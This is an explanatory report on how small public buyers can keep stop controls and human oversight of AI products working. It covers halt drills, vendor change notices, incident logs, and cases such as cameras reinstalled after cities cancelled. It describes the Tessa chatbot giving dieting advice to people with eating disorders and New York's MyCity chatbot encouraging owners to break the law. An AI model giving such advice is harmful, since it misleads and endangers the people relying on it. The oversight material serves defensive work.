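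The researchers couldn't experiment on the live system, so they trained a replica on the college's records and treated it as sealed. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer, none of which changed the replica, and measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

Before these fixes, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. One of them changes borderline predictions to favour a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' version assumed that this was the smallest group. When applied to residency, it therefore favoured international students, who already had better predictions, and the gap widened from 16 percentage points to almost 21.

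A favourable prediction can also hurt a student, because no adviser calls a struggling student who is predicted to succeed. Among international students who were unsuccessful, another method that judged disadvantage by group size raised the share predicted to succeed from 56% to 77%. The method that came closest to equal rates for the two groups did so by flagging more than half of all students, when advisers could realistically handle between 8% and 25%. McConvey and colleagues call such results "fairness theatre", because the figures on a dashboard can converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

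The study concerns fairness at one college under simulated constraints, and the researchers don't claim that their replica makes the same predictions as the real system. Some of the damage was avoidable, because the first method narrowed the gap when the researchers identified the disadvantaged group by the actual disparities instead of by its size. A careful college could have done the same, though it would still have been moving errors from one group of students to another.

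The difference between finding a fault and repairing it also applies to the benefits office. With outputs and the students' later results, the researchers could work out exactly whom the replica had failed, but they had only clumsy ways of correcting it. When a halt fails, the office's clerks can prove that letters kept arriving, but only the vendor can rewrite the queue. Unlike the college, the office can hold back every letter in its own mailing system while it waits.

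### Sharing the expertise

Few small buyers can employ someone to read audit reports and run stop tests, but a group of them could share the work.

The simplest way is for one buyer to assess a product and others to reuse the result. GovRAMP already does something like this for security by letting many governments rely on one review. But assessments go out of date, which is why EDUCAUSE closed its index of completed questionnaires. A stop control may also behave differently for each buyer. An agent that halts cleanly with one county's mailing system could leave letters in another's. A shared assessment is therefore good reason to expect a product to pass, but each buyer should still run a few trials of its own.

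Buyers can also form a coalition to combine their purchasing power, and the GovAI Coalition shows that this can get vendors to respond. Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 50 vendors take part in its activities, and that vendors must in practice complete its FactSheet to join or to sell to its members. The weak answers on those forms show the limits of requiring only paperwork. The coalition could also ask for the log of a stop test, which would take a vendor with a working control about a morning to produce. It might hesitate, because heavier requirements could discourage vendors from joining.

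A regional test team would go further by running the trials for every school or agency in its area. One advantage is that it could combine the results. Suppose ten districts buy the same tutoring agent and each runs six successful stop trials, which takes a little over a day. Using the formula for acceptance tests, each district alone can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 39%. Combining all 60 trials lowers that limit to about 5%. The results can be combined only if the districts use the same version with similar settings, which the team could check.

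The evidence that specialists would find more problems is indirect, but it is encouraging that the comptroller found 17 potential problems where the department found one. The best objection also comes from New York, where the consumer department could already ask a technology office for help but seldom did. A regional team would probably need a fixed place in the process, such as a rule that no district pays for an agent until the team has reported.

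Publishing test results would help buyers that belong to no group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally, in a standard format, and keeping old versions. But Local Law 144 left publication to the organisations that had the most to lose from a bad result, and a register of stop tests that relied on vendors would probably contain mostly successes. Buyers should therefore submit the results themselves, and list each test before they run it so that readers can see when a result is missing. Vendors could fairly object that a published failure would damage them long after they had fixed the fault. Each entry should therefore give the product's version and settings, and show the results of any later tests alongside the original.

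## Keeping the stop control working after launch

The benefits office's acceptance test covers one version of the letter agent and the staff who were there that morning. A year later, the vendor will probably have updated the agent several times, and the deputy who knew where to find the stop setting may have left. Four jobs keep the control usable. Each needs a named person to do it, who doesn't have to be an engineer.

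| Job | Who does it | How often | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for vendor changes | One named owner for each product | Release notes weekly; a fixed set of questions monthly and after every update | A user finds a new feature before the owner does |
| Staff the monitoring | A named reader on each shift | Whenever the product runs | The reader approves everything, or misses errors that a colleague planted |
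| Rehearse the halt | The duty manager or a deputy, with someone else keeping time | Every three months and after any significant change | Somebody who needed the order never got it |
| Record and report incidents | Whoever sees the problem, with a monthly review by the owner | The same day | The log stays empty |

### Watching for changes by the vendor

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. The researchers who built it had written all its answers in advance because they thought AI wasn't ready to talk to people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa as a free service, added a question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade. It used generative AI, so Tessa could give answers that nobody had written or approved.

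In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa, NEDA's chatbot. It told her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and said she could lose one to two pounds a week. She sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa down in less than 24 hours. The shutdown was reasonably fast once NEDA had the screenshots, but it came at least five months after the upgrade.

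Cass's founder says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA wouldn't have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody sent a notice about this one.

NEDA also had a warning in October 2022, when it passed on a complaint that Tessa was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Someone quickly removed the wording. Cass's founder blames the original script, but a leader of the team that built Tessa denies that the team wrote it. Either way, an unfamiliar answer from a chatbot with a fixed script was a good reason to ask what had changed. NEDA still seems to have trusted the script, since a representative told Gizmodo before the halt that Tessa "can't go off script".

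NEDA could have checked this without technical knowledge by having a staff member ask the product the same 20 questions each month and compare the answers with the previous month's. If a product has a fixed script, any new sentence shows that someone has changed it. The comparison is less conclusive for a product that words its answers differently each time, so the owner should also look for new buttons, message types and logins.

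The manual fallback can also change after launch. NEDA had to stop its chatbot, Tessa, at about the time it was closing a helpline that had run for more than 20 years. The charity says these were separate decisions. It still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but no person or chatbot to talk to.

Knowing about a change doesn't help a buyer much if they can't refuse it. On 4 April 2023, Turnitin added a detector of AI-written text to the plagiarism software that universities already used, reaching more than 62 million students (Turnitin, 2023). Wonkhe's *It looks like you’re trying to assess a student* found a pre-launch company FAQ stating that every customer would get the detector and could not opt out or test it first.

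Some universities kept Turnitin's AI detector off. The University of British Columbia didn't enable it because the release came too fast for the university's usual vetting (UBC, 2023). UCLA's *Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection “Preview” Feature* announced a temporary opt-out, and the University of Manchester told staff it was opting out along with most British universities. Yet more than three weeks after the launch, the University of Arizona's *Turnitin Adapts to AI* (2023) reported that Turnitin had provided no opt-out. Arizona's team was finding the detector unreliable but could only warn staff not to treat the results as proof of misconduct.

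It isn't clear why Arizona lacked a switch that UCLA had. The two may have had different contracts, or UCLA may have pressed the vendor harder. A buyer can't assume that it has a control just because another customer of the same vendor has one. Manchester also objected that the launch fell at the start of its assessment period. A school could reasonably ask its vendor to make no changes during exam weeks, when staff have the least time to check them.

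GovRAMP notifies agencies when generative AI enters a product, which would have helped NEDA more than it would have helped Arizona. Leah McGrath, GovRAMP's executive director, told a panel covered by StateTech that the notice is a prompt to talk to the vendor before the agency discovers the change itself. If an email had told NEDA that Tessa could now write its own answers, NEDA would very likely have objected. Turnitin's customers could learn about its detector in time, but Arizona needed a way to refuse it.

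The trigger may also be too narrow for some buyers. Software that judges whether a student used AI doesn't have to generate anything, so a rule about generative AI might not cover it. A buyer's own list should include any new feature that affects a decision about a person, whatever technology it uses.

Someone has to receive these notices and act on them. The Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, a template for public agencies, gives each department an AI lead, who is the natural person to do this. The handbook also allows a new review when a vendor updates a product, but its regular monitoring consists of annual reports, usually on data use and effectiveness. A stop control that breaks between reports could easily stay broken until the next one. The AI lead should repeat a short stop test after every significant update and whenever the contract's change notice arrives.

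### What people can and can't supervise

Suppose the benefits office promises that a clerk will approve each of the letter agent's 120 letters an hour. That gives the clerk 30 seconds per letter, with no breaks. Comparing a letter with its case file takes longer than that, so the clerk soon starts approving letters without really reading them.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite having evidence that it is wrong, makes this worse. Rare errors probably encourage the habit, because a doctor who has just read a hundred accurate sentences in AI-written clinical notes has little reason to doubt the next. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), cites a study of such notes that found inventions in 1.5% of sentences. The study rated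 44% of the inventions as serious enough to affect a patient's care, which is about one serious invention in every 150 sentences.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that they follow the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. They also shift blame from the officials who chose the tool and the vendors who sold it to the clerk who failed to catch the mistake. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the oversight they propose, and then to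 submit both claims to public review.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a person to notice a fault. But much of the evidence concerns people who correct an algorithm one case at a time, and deciding to stop a product is less demanding. For example, a nurse can see that forty alerts are far too many without knowing which one is wrong.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

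The nurses' complaints fit the figures in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which covers Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

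The extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward, and that hospitals using such a system have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable its alerts quickly.

The pause also did patients relatively little harm. Researchers later checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 and 2019. It had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. If it did no better in 2020, turning it off removed warnings for at most about a third of cases, and staff would have spotted some of those anyway. Michigan had an easy, safe fallback because its doctors and nurses had never stopped looking for sepsis themselves.

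Tracking the share of patients with alerts might have prompted the pause sooner. An alarm set at one and a half times the usual 9% would have gone off in the third week after the first case, when the average share across the 24 hospitals reached 15%, and Michigan might have paused about a week earlier. The total number of alerts would have been a poor guide, because it was only 13% above its earlier level that week. Buyers should track a rate, such as alerts per patient or complaints per hundred letters, as well as a total.

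Green could fairly answer that the nurses noticed the problem because there were so many alerts. If the model had sent the usual number of alerts about the wrong patients, they might have noticed nothing. So an office should rely on people only for faults it has seen them catch. Once a month, a colleague can slip a few letters containing errors into the sample that the reader checks and record how many the reader finds. This gives the office some of the evidence Green asks for. If the reader keeps missing wrong amounts, the office needs an automatic check on amounts.

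### Making sure the order arrives

On 20 October 2025, an AI gun detector that searches images from school security cameras flagged a student holding a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Reviewers cancelled the false alarm from the detector, made by Omnilert, within two minutes, but armed police still came. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police.

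| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

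Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed Taki Allen, who was 16 and waiting for a ride home from football practice. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that when they saw the picture afterwards, several of them thought it looked more like a bag than a gun.

Communication first failed between the reviewers and the principal, who still didn't know at 7:17 what the reviewers had decided by 7:06. The Baltimore Banner reports the explanation from the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed its link to a video, and paused the video to zoom in on a student's hand. The cancellation came as another text, which is easy to miss while zooming in on a phone. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

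A second safeguard could still have worked. Apparently neither the school's officer nor the precinct checked whether the alert was still active, even though ten of the 15 people who received it worked for the police and a police official had helped to cancel it.

Students sued the school district, the police department and Omnilert in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges in *Omnilert Litigation* that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of the original alert. If so, cancelling the alert could not have changed what the officer saw, because a screenshot doesn't update.

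The district runs the detector, the text messages and the review as one safety system. That system sent armed police to a teenager with a bag of chips, even though, as the district's superintendent said, the reviewers caught the error. She also said that "the program did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. Judging the software separately from the people around it is close to what Green warns about.

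The district responded mostly with training. It promised reminders in its annual safety sessions and told administrators to take concerns straight to senior staff. The inspector general recommended holding two training sessions a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of texts so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Training is the weakest of these measures. The district said it had trained principals before the system went live, but it provided no attendance logs, so investigators couldn't verify this.

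The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents one of the parties and is not neutral, recommends automatically recording cancellations in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. This is a better approach because it would work even if a principal missed a text.

The district could also withhold alerts from principals until the reviewers have decided, but if the gun is real, a principal may need those two minutes. A link that always opens the alert's current status, with "cancelled" across the picture if the alert has been cancelled, would avoid that delay. Fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts have required a call to the police, so principals should expect most alerts they open to be cancelled.

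A school or office can test this link by sending a halt order and a cancellation to everyone on the list and asking each person to acknowledge both. How often to rehearse depends on how long the buyer can tolerate a broken control that nobody knows about. If a control is equally likely to break at any time, and staff repair it whenever a test reveals a fault, then approximately:

chance that it is broken when needed = time between tests ÷ (2 × average time between breakages)

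If a control breaks once every two years on average, the chance that it is broken when someone needs it is about 2% with monthly tests, 6% with quarterly tests and 21% with yearly tests. The formula gives 25% for yearly tests because it slightly overstates the risk at longer intervals. Quarterly tests seem a sensible minimum for the letter agent, and the specimen clause already allows four a year. An agent that can do more harm needs more frequent tests.

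### Recording incidents where someone can find them

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In January 2026, before finishing its full review, the VA's inspector general sent health officials a memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning of a risk to patients. The VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials in charge of AI hadn't coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools.

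The VA Office of Inspector General published its full review in June. The office had searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. The tools may have caused no harm, or staff may have reported harm without mentioning AI, because the system's list of causes didn't include it and the department had no way to tell which notes a chat tool had written. A manager might have filed a report under what happened to the patient and never learned that AI was involved. The patient safety center had asked for an AI category in 2025 but hadn't received a decision.

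Staff were using the tools for patients. The inspector general looked at 135 instructions that employees had shared with each other and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing notes. The department was also piloting a dedicated note-writing product, Ambient AI Scribe, which it treated as "high-impact" under the White House rules. It hadn't put the chat tools in that category, so they did similar work without the safeguards those rules require.

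Department leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed each user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This has some merit, because the same White House memorandum directs agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and a busy clinic doesn't want a committee to review every prompt. But an individual doctor sees only their own notes. If one instruction makes the tool leave out allergies in fifty clinics, each doctor may find a single odd omission, correct it and move on.

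After the January memorandum, the department gave the patient safety center a place on an AI subcommittee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. It agreed with two of the June report's three recommendations, accepted the third in principle, and set April 2027 as the target for all three.

A small organisation can do the equivalent in a day. It adds one question to its existing incident form ("Was an AI product involved? Yes, no, don't know") and asks staff to mark any record that an AI product drafted. The form should also let staff report near misses, such as a wrong letter that a clerk caught in time.

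Each log entry needs a cause, or a note that nobody has found one. In the Tessa case, Cass's founder described another incident from early 2023 that NEDA had reported and the company had fixed. NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know which incident he meant. If both organizations had kept a copy of the same log, they could have checked quickly, and a third complaint about dieting would have looked like part of a pattern.

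An empty log should worry the owner. If the letter agent has sent 19,200 letters in a month and nobody has reported any problems, the most likely explanation is that people aren't reporting them. The owner can check by phoning a few caseworkers, or by planting an error and seeing whether anyone reports it.

### A half-day drill

A village school with forty licences for a tutoring agent can test all of this in one morning, on a training day when pupils are at home. The test needs an organiser, the person who usually reads the agent's messages, a deputy who can order a halt, and a few teachers. The agent works with an invented class and invented parents, whose email accounts staff can open.

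| Start | What staff do | Figures to record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The product's owner compares its features, settings and logins with the notes from the last drill, and asks the 20 fixed questions | Changes that the vendor hadn't announced |
| 9:45 | The reader checks 50 messages, among which the organiser has hidden five wrong ones | Wrong messages found; minutes until the first |
| 10:30 | The reader reports a fault while the usual administrator is "away", and the deputy halts the agent | Minutes from the report to the order; minutes from the order to the last message |
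| 11:00 | The deputy sends all staff a warning about the agent, then a second message withdrawing it | People who saw only the warning; minutes until the last acknowledgement |
| 11:20 | Teachers do the agent's most urgent work by hand | Tasks finished in 25 minutes, and the number due |
| 11:45 | The deputy restarts the agent for the invented class only | Duplicate or missing messages |
| 12:00 | The reader fills in the incident form, and a colleague who missed the drill tries to reconstruct the morning from the form and the logs | Events that the colleague can't place or explain |

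The school shouldn't rely too heavily on one good result. By the formula for acceptance tests, a reader who finds all five wrong messages in a drill could still miss up to 45% of wrong messages in general. People are also more alert when they know they are in a drill, so planting a few wrong messages unannounced during term gives a fairer estimate of how many they miss.

The times are most useful when the school adds them up and compares one drill with the next. Suppose the agent sends 40 messages an hour and the delays total 45 minutes, long enough for it to send 30 messages. If a new deputy takes 18 minutes longer to order the halt at the next drill, the total rises to 42 messages, and the school should train the new deputy.

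The drill can't measure how long a real fault would run before the reader looked, so the school should add the longest gap between the reader's usual checks to the time measured in the drill.

The school should decide before the drill which results mean that the agent stays off. The two clearest are a late last message and a person who saw the warning but never saw it withdrawn. The vendor has to repair the fault behind a late message, while the school can usually fix a missed withdrawal that afternoon by correcting its contact list. In both cases the agent should stay off until staff have successfully repeated that part of the drill, even if teachers have to mark Monday's homework by hand.

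## Suspending or ending the service: what happened when buyers tried

A drill takes only a few hours, and the vendor has little reason to resist it. Buyers have had more trouble suspending a service for weeks or ending it for good, though seldom because the off switch itself failed. Some cities switched off their licence-plate cameras, then found the vendor's contractors reinstalling them. Schools could stop using a weapons scanner by sending pupils around it, but they still owed years of fees. New York City left a faulty chatbot running for almost two years after reporters showed that it was giving illegal advice.

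### Evanston's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety supplies cities with cameras that read licence plates and software for searching the results. It usually keeps ownership of the cameras. Law Insider's *Ownership of Hardware* reproduces a term from two of Flock's agreements with public agencies. The agency must not interfere with Flock's ownership, and Flock removes the cameras free of charge when the agreement expires. Flock also holds the pictures. When the police department in Evanston, near Chicago, replied to a records request, it explained that "we do not have the server" (MuckRock, *FOIA*, 2023).

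In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois camera data. On 26 August, Evanston deactivated all 19 of its cameras and gave Flock 30 days' notice, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). During those 30 days, Evanston's police could still search data shared by other agencies, but the city collected and shared no data of its own. This was a sensible way to use a notice period, because the data sharing that worried the city stopped immediately.

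Flock took down 15 of Evanston's 18 fixed cameras by 8 September and then reinstalled all of them, apparently without the city's permission, according to Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*. The city sent a cease-and-desist order. It also wrapped the cameras in plastic sheeting to make sure they weren't photographing anyone, as the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them* reported. Flock said the cameras were inactive and that it would uninstall them, but it didn't tell the RoundTable when, or why it had put them back up.

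Evanston had the right to suspend the service and used it promptly, but it could not confirm that a camera was off, because Flock ran both the camera and the server. Covering a camera with plastic sheeting is crude, but anyone walking past can check it. Dayton, Ohio, put rubbish bags over all 72 of its cameras for this reason. Fortune (2026) reports that the cameras had already stopped working and that officials covered them to reassure residents.

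### Why the cameras kept returning

Flock's contractors also put cameras back in other cities that had stopped using them.

| City | What the city had done | What happened next | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston, Illinois | Deactivated 19 cameras in August 2025 | Flock removed 15, then reinstalled them | None, when a local newspaper asked |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Deactivated and removed 16 cameras in October 2025 | Flock's technicians installed two in November | Nobody had cancelled an old work order |
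| Grass Valley, California | Removed its cameras after ending the programme in August 2026 | A crew replaced cameras at several sites | Maintenance software had treated the missing cameras as failures |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Unplugged its cameras in autumn 2026 | A contractor replaced one on 4 November | The contractor said the old one was "broken" |

CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations* describes how cameras that police had removed were put back up. Flock said the police had taken the cameras down before it finished processing the cancellation, so the cameras appeared to be offline and an automated maintenance system generated orders to replace them. The police said they had sent termination notices by email and certified mail and received no response.

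The failure came after the cameras had been stopped. Software that receives only an "offline" signal can't distinguish a camera that a customer has stopped from one that has broken, so a company that repairs offline cameras promptly will also restart ones its customers chose to stop. This explanation is plausible and makes deliberate defiance less likely, but it is a poor excuse because Flock already knew about the problem. About nine months earlier, it had told Cambridge about the two cameras installed under the old work order, and the city responded by ending the contract for a "material breach of our trust and the agreement", according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025).

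The Plymouth account comes mainly from Joel Feder, a journalist with a personal stake in it, since police there wrongly stopped him and his wife in June 2026 after tracking them with Flock's cameras. But the dates come from the police chief's statements. Feder reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026) that the council voted to end the programme on 22 September. The next morning the police suspended all their user accounts and notified Flock, and a formal letter followed. After more than a week without a reply from the company's headquarters, the chief had the power cords pulled "in order to be sure" that the cameras weren't recording.

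Suspending the accounts had stopped officers from searching the data, but it didn't show that the cameras had stopped collecting data. If they hadn't, the stop time was more than a week. When a contractor later replaced one of the unplugged cameras, the police learned about it from a reporter, according to Feder's *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (2026). Dayton, Minnesota, also found that cameras had been reinstalled while its programme was on hold, according to Hunter's *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to* (2026).

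Letting a contract expire is no safer. In Verona, Wisconsin, the council voted not to renew its contract, which lapsed in December, but the cameras were still up in February, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. Emails in 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* show that Flock told the city not to take the cameras down and that one of its employees was unsure whether anyone could disable them remotely. A work order listed the cameras for maintenance. Flock blamed the mix-up on Verona's decision to let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, although Flock has agreements that promise removal on expiry.

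A benefits office could face the same problem with software. If the vendor's servers restart any inactive agent, the letter agent might be writing again by Monday. The specimen clause allows only the buyer to restart the product, but it has no effect on the maintenance system unless someone at the vendor changes a record there. The office should ask the vendor to confirm in writing, within a day of any long halt, that it has marked the product as stopped by the customer and cancelled scheduled restarts. The office can test this before acceptance by leaving the agent off for a weekend.

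### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons as people walk through. A school can stop using one at any time if it has another way to search bags, but it may still have to pay for the scanner. Evolv's contracts generally lock customers in for several years, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection regulator.

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC's settlement with the company let some schools cancel their contracts. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that only schools that signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 were eligible, and NBC Chicago reports that they had 60 days to decide. Evolv said the inquiry was about its past marketing materials and that it had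 always encouraged customers to run their own tests.

The eligibility dates excluded many buyers. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's public schools, a separate district from Baltimore County's, signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating. That was too late to qualify. Spread evenly, the fee comes to about $1.37 million a year. If the contract had no early exit, a district that stopped using the scanners after one year would still owe about $4.1 million.

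One FTC commissioner, Holyoak (2024), opposed requiring Evolv to tell schools that they could cancel on their own, but supported the rest of the settlement, including the case against Evolv's claims. This objection has some merit, because a school that was happy with its scanners could cancel just to avoid paying. The right doesn't seem to have led many schools to cancel, though. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong customer loyalty and high satisfaction, but also quotes the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt on the "big gap between the promises and the reality".

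A school can't count on a regulator's settlement to cover the dates of its contract. At least one district, in Utica, New York, withdrew in 2022 after an incident involving a student, two years before the FTC acted. Others could ask for a contract term like the settlement's that lets them cancel without charge if a material claim in the vendor's bid proves false. The specimen clause for the letter agent lets the office leave if the stop control fails, but the office would need to add a sentence to cover false claims about accuracy.

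### AllHere's collapse in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school district agreed to pay AllHere $6 million over five years for a chatbot called Ed, and had paid about half when the service ended, according to Privacy International's *$3 million chatbot lasts three months in LA schools*. Ed launched in March 2024, and by mid-June AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave and lost its chief executive.

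The district then removed the chatbot because AllHere's staff could no longer supervise it, LAist reported. The vendor's financial problems had forced the district's decision. The district also stopped payment on a pending invoice. Its officials said the chatbot would return only when they had restored the "human-in-the-loop aspect".

District officials were right to halt the software, which might otherwise have gone on answering parents for weeks with nobody monitoring it. The halt also did fairly little harm, since the district owned the rest of Ed and families could still use most of it. The monitoring arrangement failed because the people doing it worked for a company that had run out of money. A district employee with access to the conversations could at least have monitored them while officials looked for a replacement.

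The district had much less control over its data. A whistleblower had alleged that AllHere handled student data carelessly. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the contract specifically prohibited some of the alleged shortcuts and that the company denied taking them. *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024) treats the shutdown as an example of how hard it is for AI projects to keep track of data. A promise to return or delete records is of little use once the engineers who could carry it out have left.

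AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and prosecutors charged its former chief executive with fraud two months later, according to Education Week (2026). The district said it had received no warning about the company's solvency. Many contracts, including a Flock agreement published by the City of Everett in Washington state, let a buyer terminate when a vendor becomes insolvent, but termination doesn't restore the service or recover the data.

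Two cheaper protections would have worked better. The first is a monthly export of the buyer's data, so that if the vendor suddenly collapses, the buyer loses at most a month of records. The second is payment in arrears. At an even rate, Los Angeles would have paid $100,000 a month, or $300,000 for the three months that families had the chatbot. AllHere built the product specially for the district, so it had a fair case for more money early on, but it is harder to see why the district had to pay half of a five-year fee so soon.

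### MyCity, the chatbot New York left running

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners information about city rules. In 2024, tests by two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it encouraged owners to break the law. On 2 April 2024, The Markup (2024) reported that the city had left the chatbot online despite the evidence. Almost 22 months later, on 30 January 2026, The Markup (2026) reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to end it, but that the city had no date for taking it down.

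The city knew about the fault and had the power to stop the chatbot. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a contract or a missing control prevented it from doing so. It failed at the second step in the sequence, when someone with authority has to decide.

The officials involved were concerned about mistakes. The commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, said on a panel that government couldn't afford to lose people's trust "even one time", after alluding to an airline whose chatbot had misinformed a customer. But at the same event a contractor praised his team for always asking, "How do we get to yes?" That question is useful for launching a product, but someone also needs the job of asking when to say no.

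New York City seems to have ended the chatbot to save money, and might still be running it if the city's budget were comfortable. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while presenting a $12 billion budget gap, and cited it as an example of waste costing about $500,000, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The chatbot was a small part of a digital project, also called MyCity, that had cost $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that officials had managed both the project and its contracts poorly.

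Setting the threshold for suspension before launch would have made inaction harder. The city could have asked the chatbot a fixed set of questions every month, as NEDA could have done with Tessa, and agreed to take it offline after a single unlawful answer until it passed. Kim's department would then have had to argue for turning it back on. That is a strict standard for a service that handles hundreds of subjects, so the city might switch off only the subject concerned. But officials should decide this in advance, because once reporters are asking questions, switching the product off looks like an admission of fault.

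### When a government withdraws the model

Some services stop for reasons outside the contract. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so everyone lost access to both models.

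The government cited national security but didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order beforehand and weren't required to (S&P Global, 2026). The department first allowed release to certain trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Global access to Fable returned the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

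Restoration came 19 days after the order. Suppose the benefits office's vendor had built the letter agent on one of those models and had no substitute. Over 12 eight-hour working days, the agent would normally write 11,520 letters. The two clerks in the office's fallback plan could write 1,152, just enough to cover the one in ten with a legal deadline. That plan might work well for an afternoon, but in an outage this long the other 10,368 letters would have to wait, some for most of a month, and the agent would need about 86 extra hours to clear them once it came back.

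A second model from another developer could keep the service running, but agents behave differently on different models, including in how reliably they pause for approval. If the vendor switches automatically, the letters continue, but the office is using a product it has never tested. The contract could let the vendor switch within a day and limit the agent to drafting until the clerks have repeated a short stop test. The other developer's model could be restricted too, since Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, according to DW.

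### The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's influence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns the opposite worry, that a vendor might interfere with a product the buyer wants to keep using. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

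The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. A California court temporarily blocked one on 26 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other while it considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

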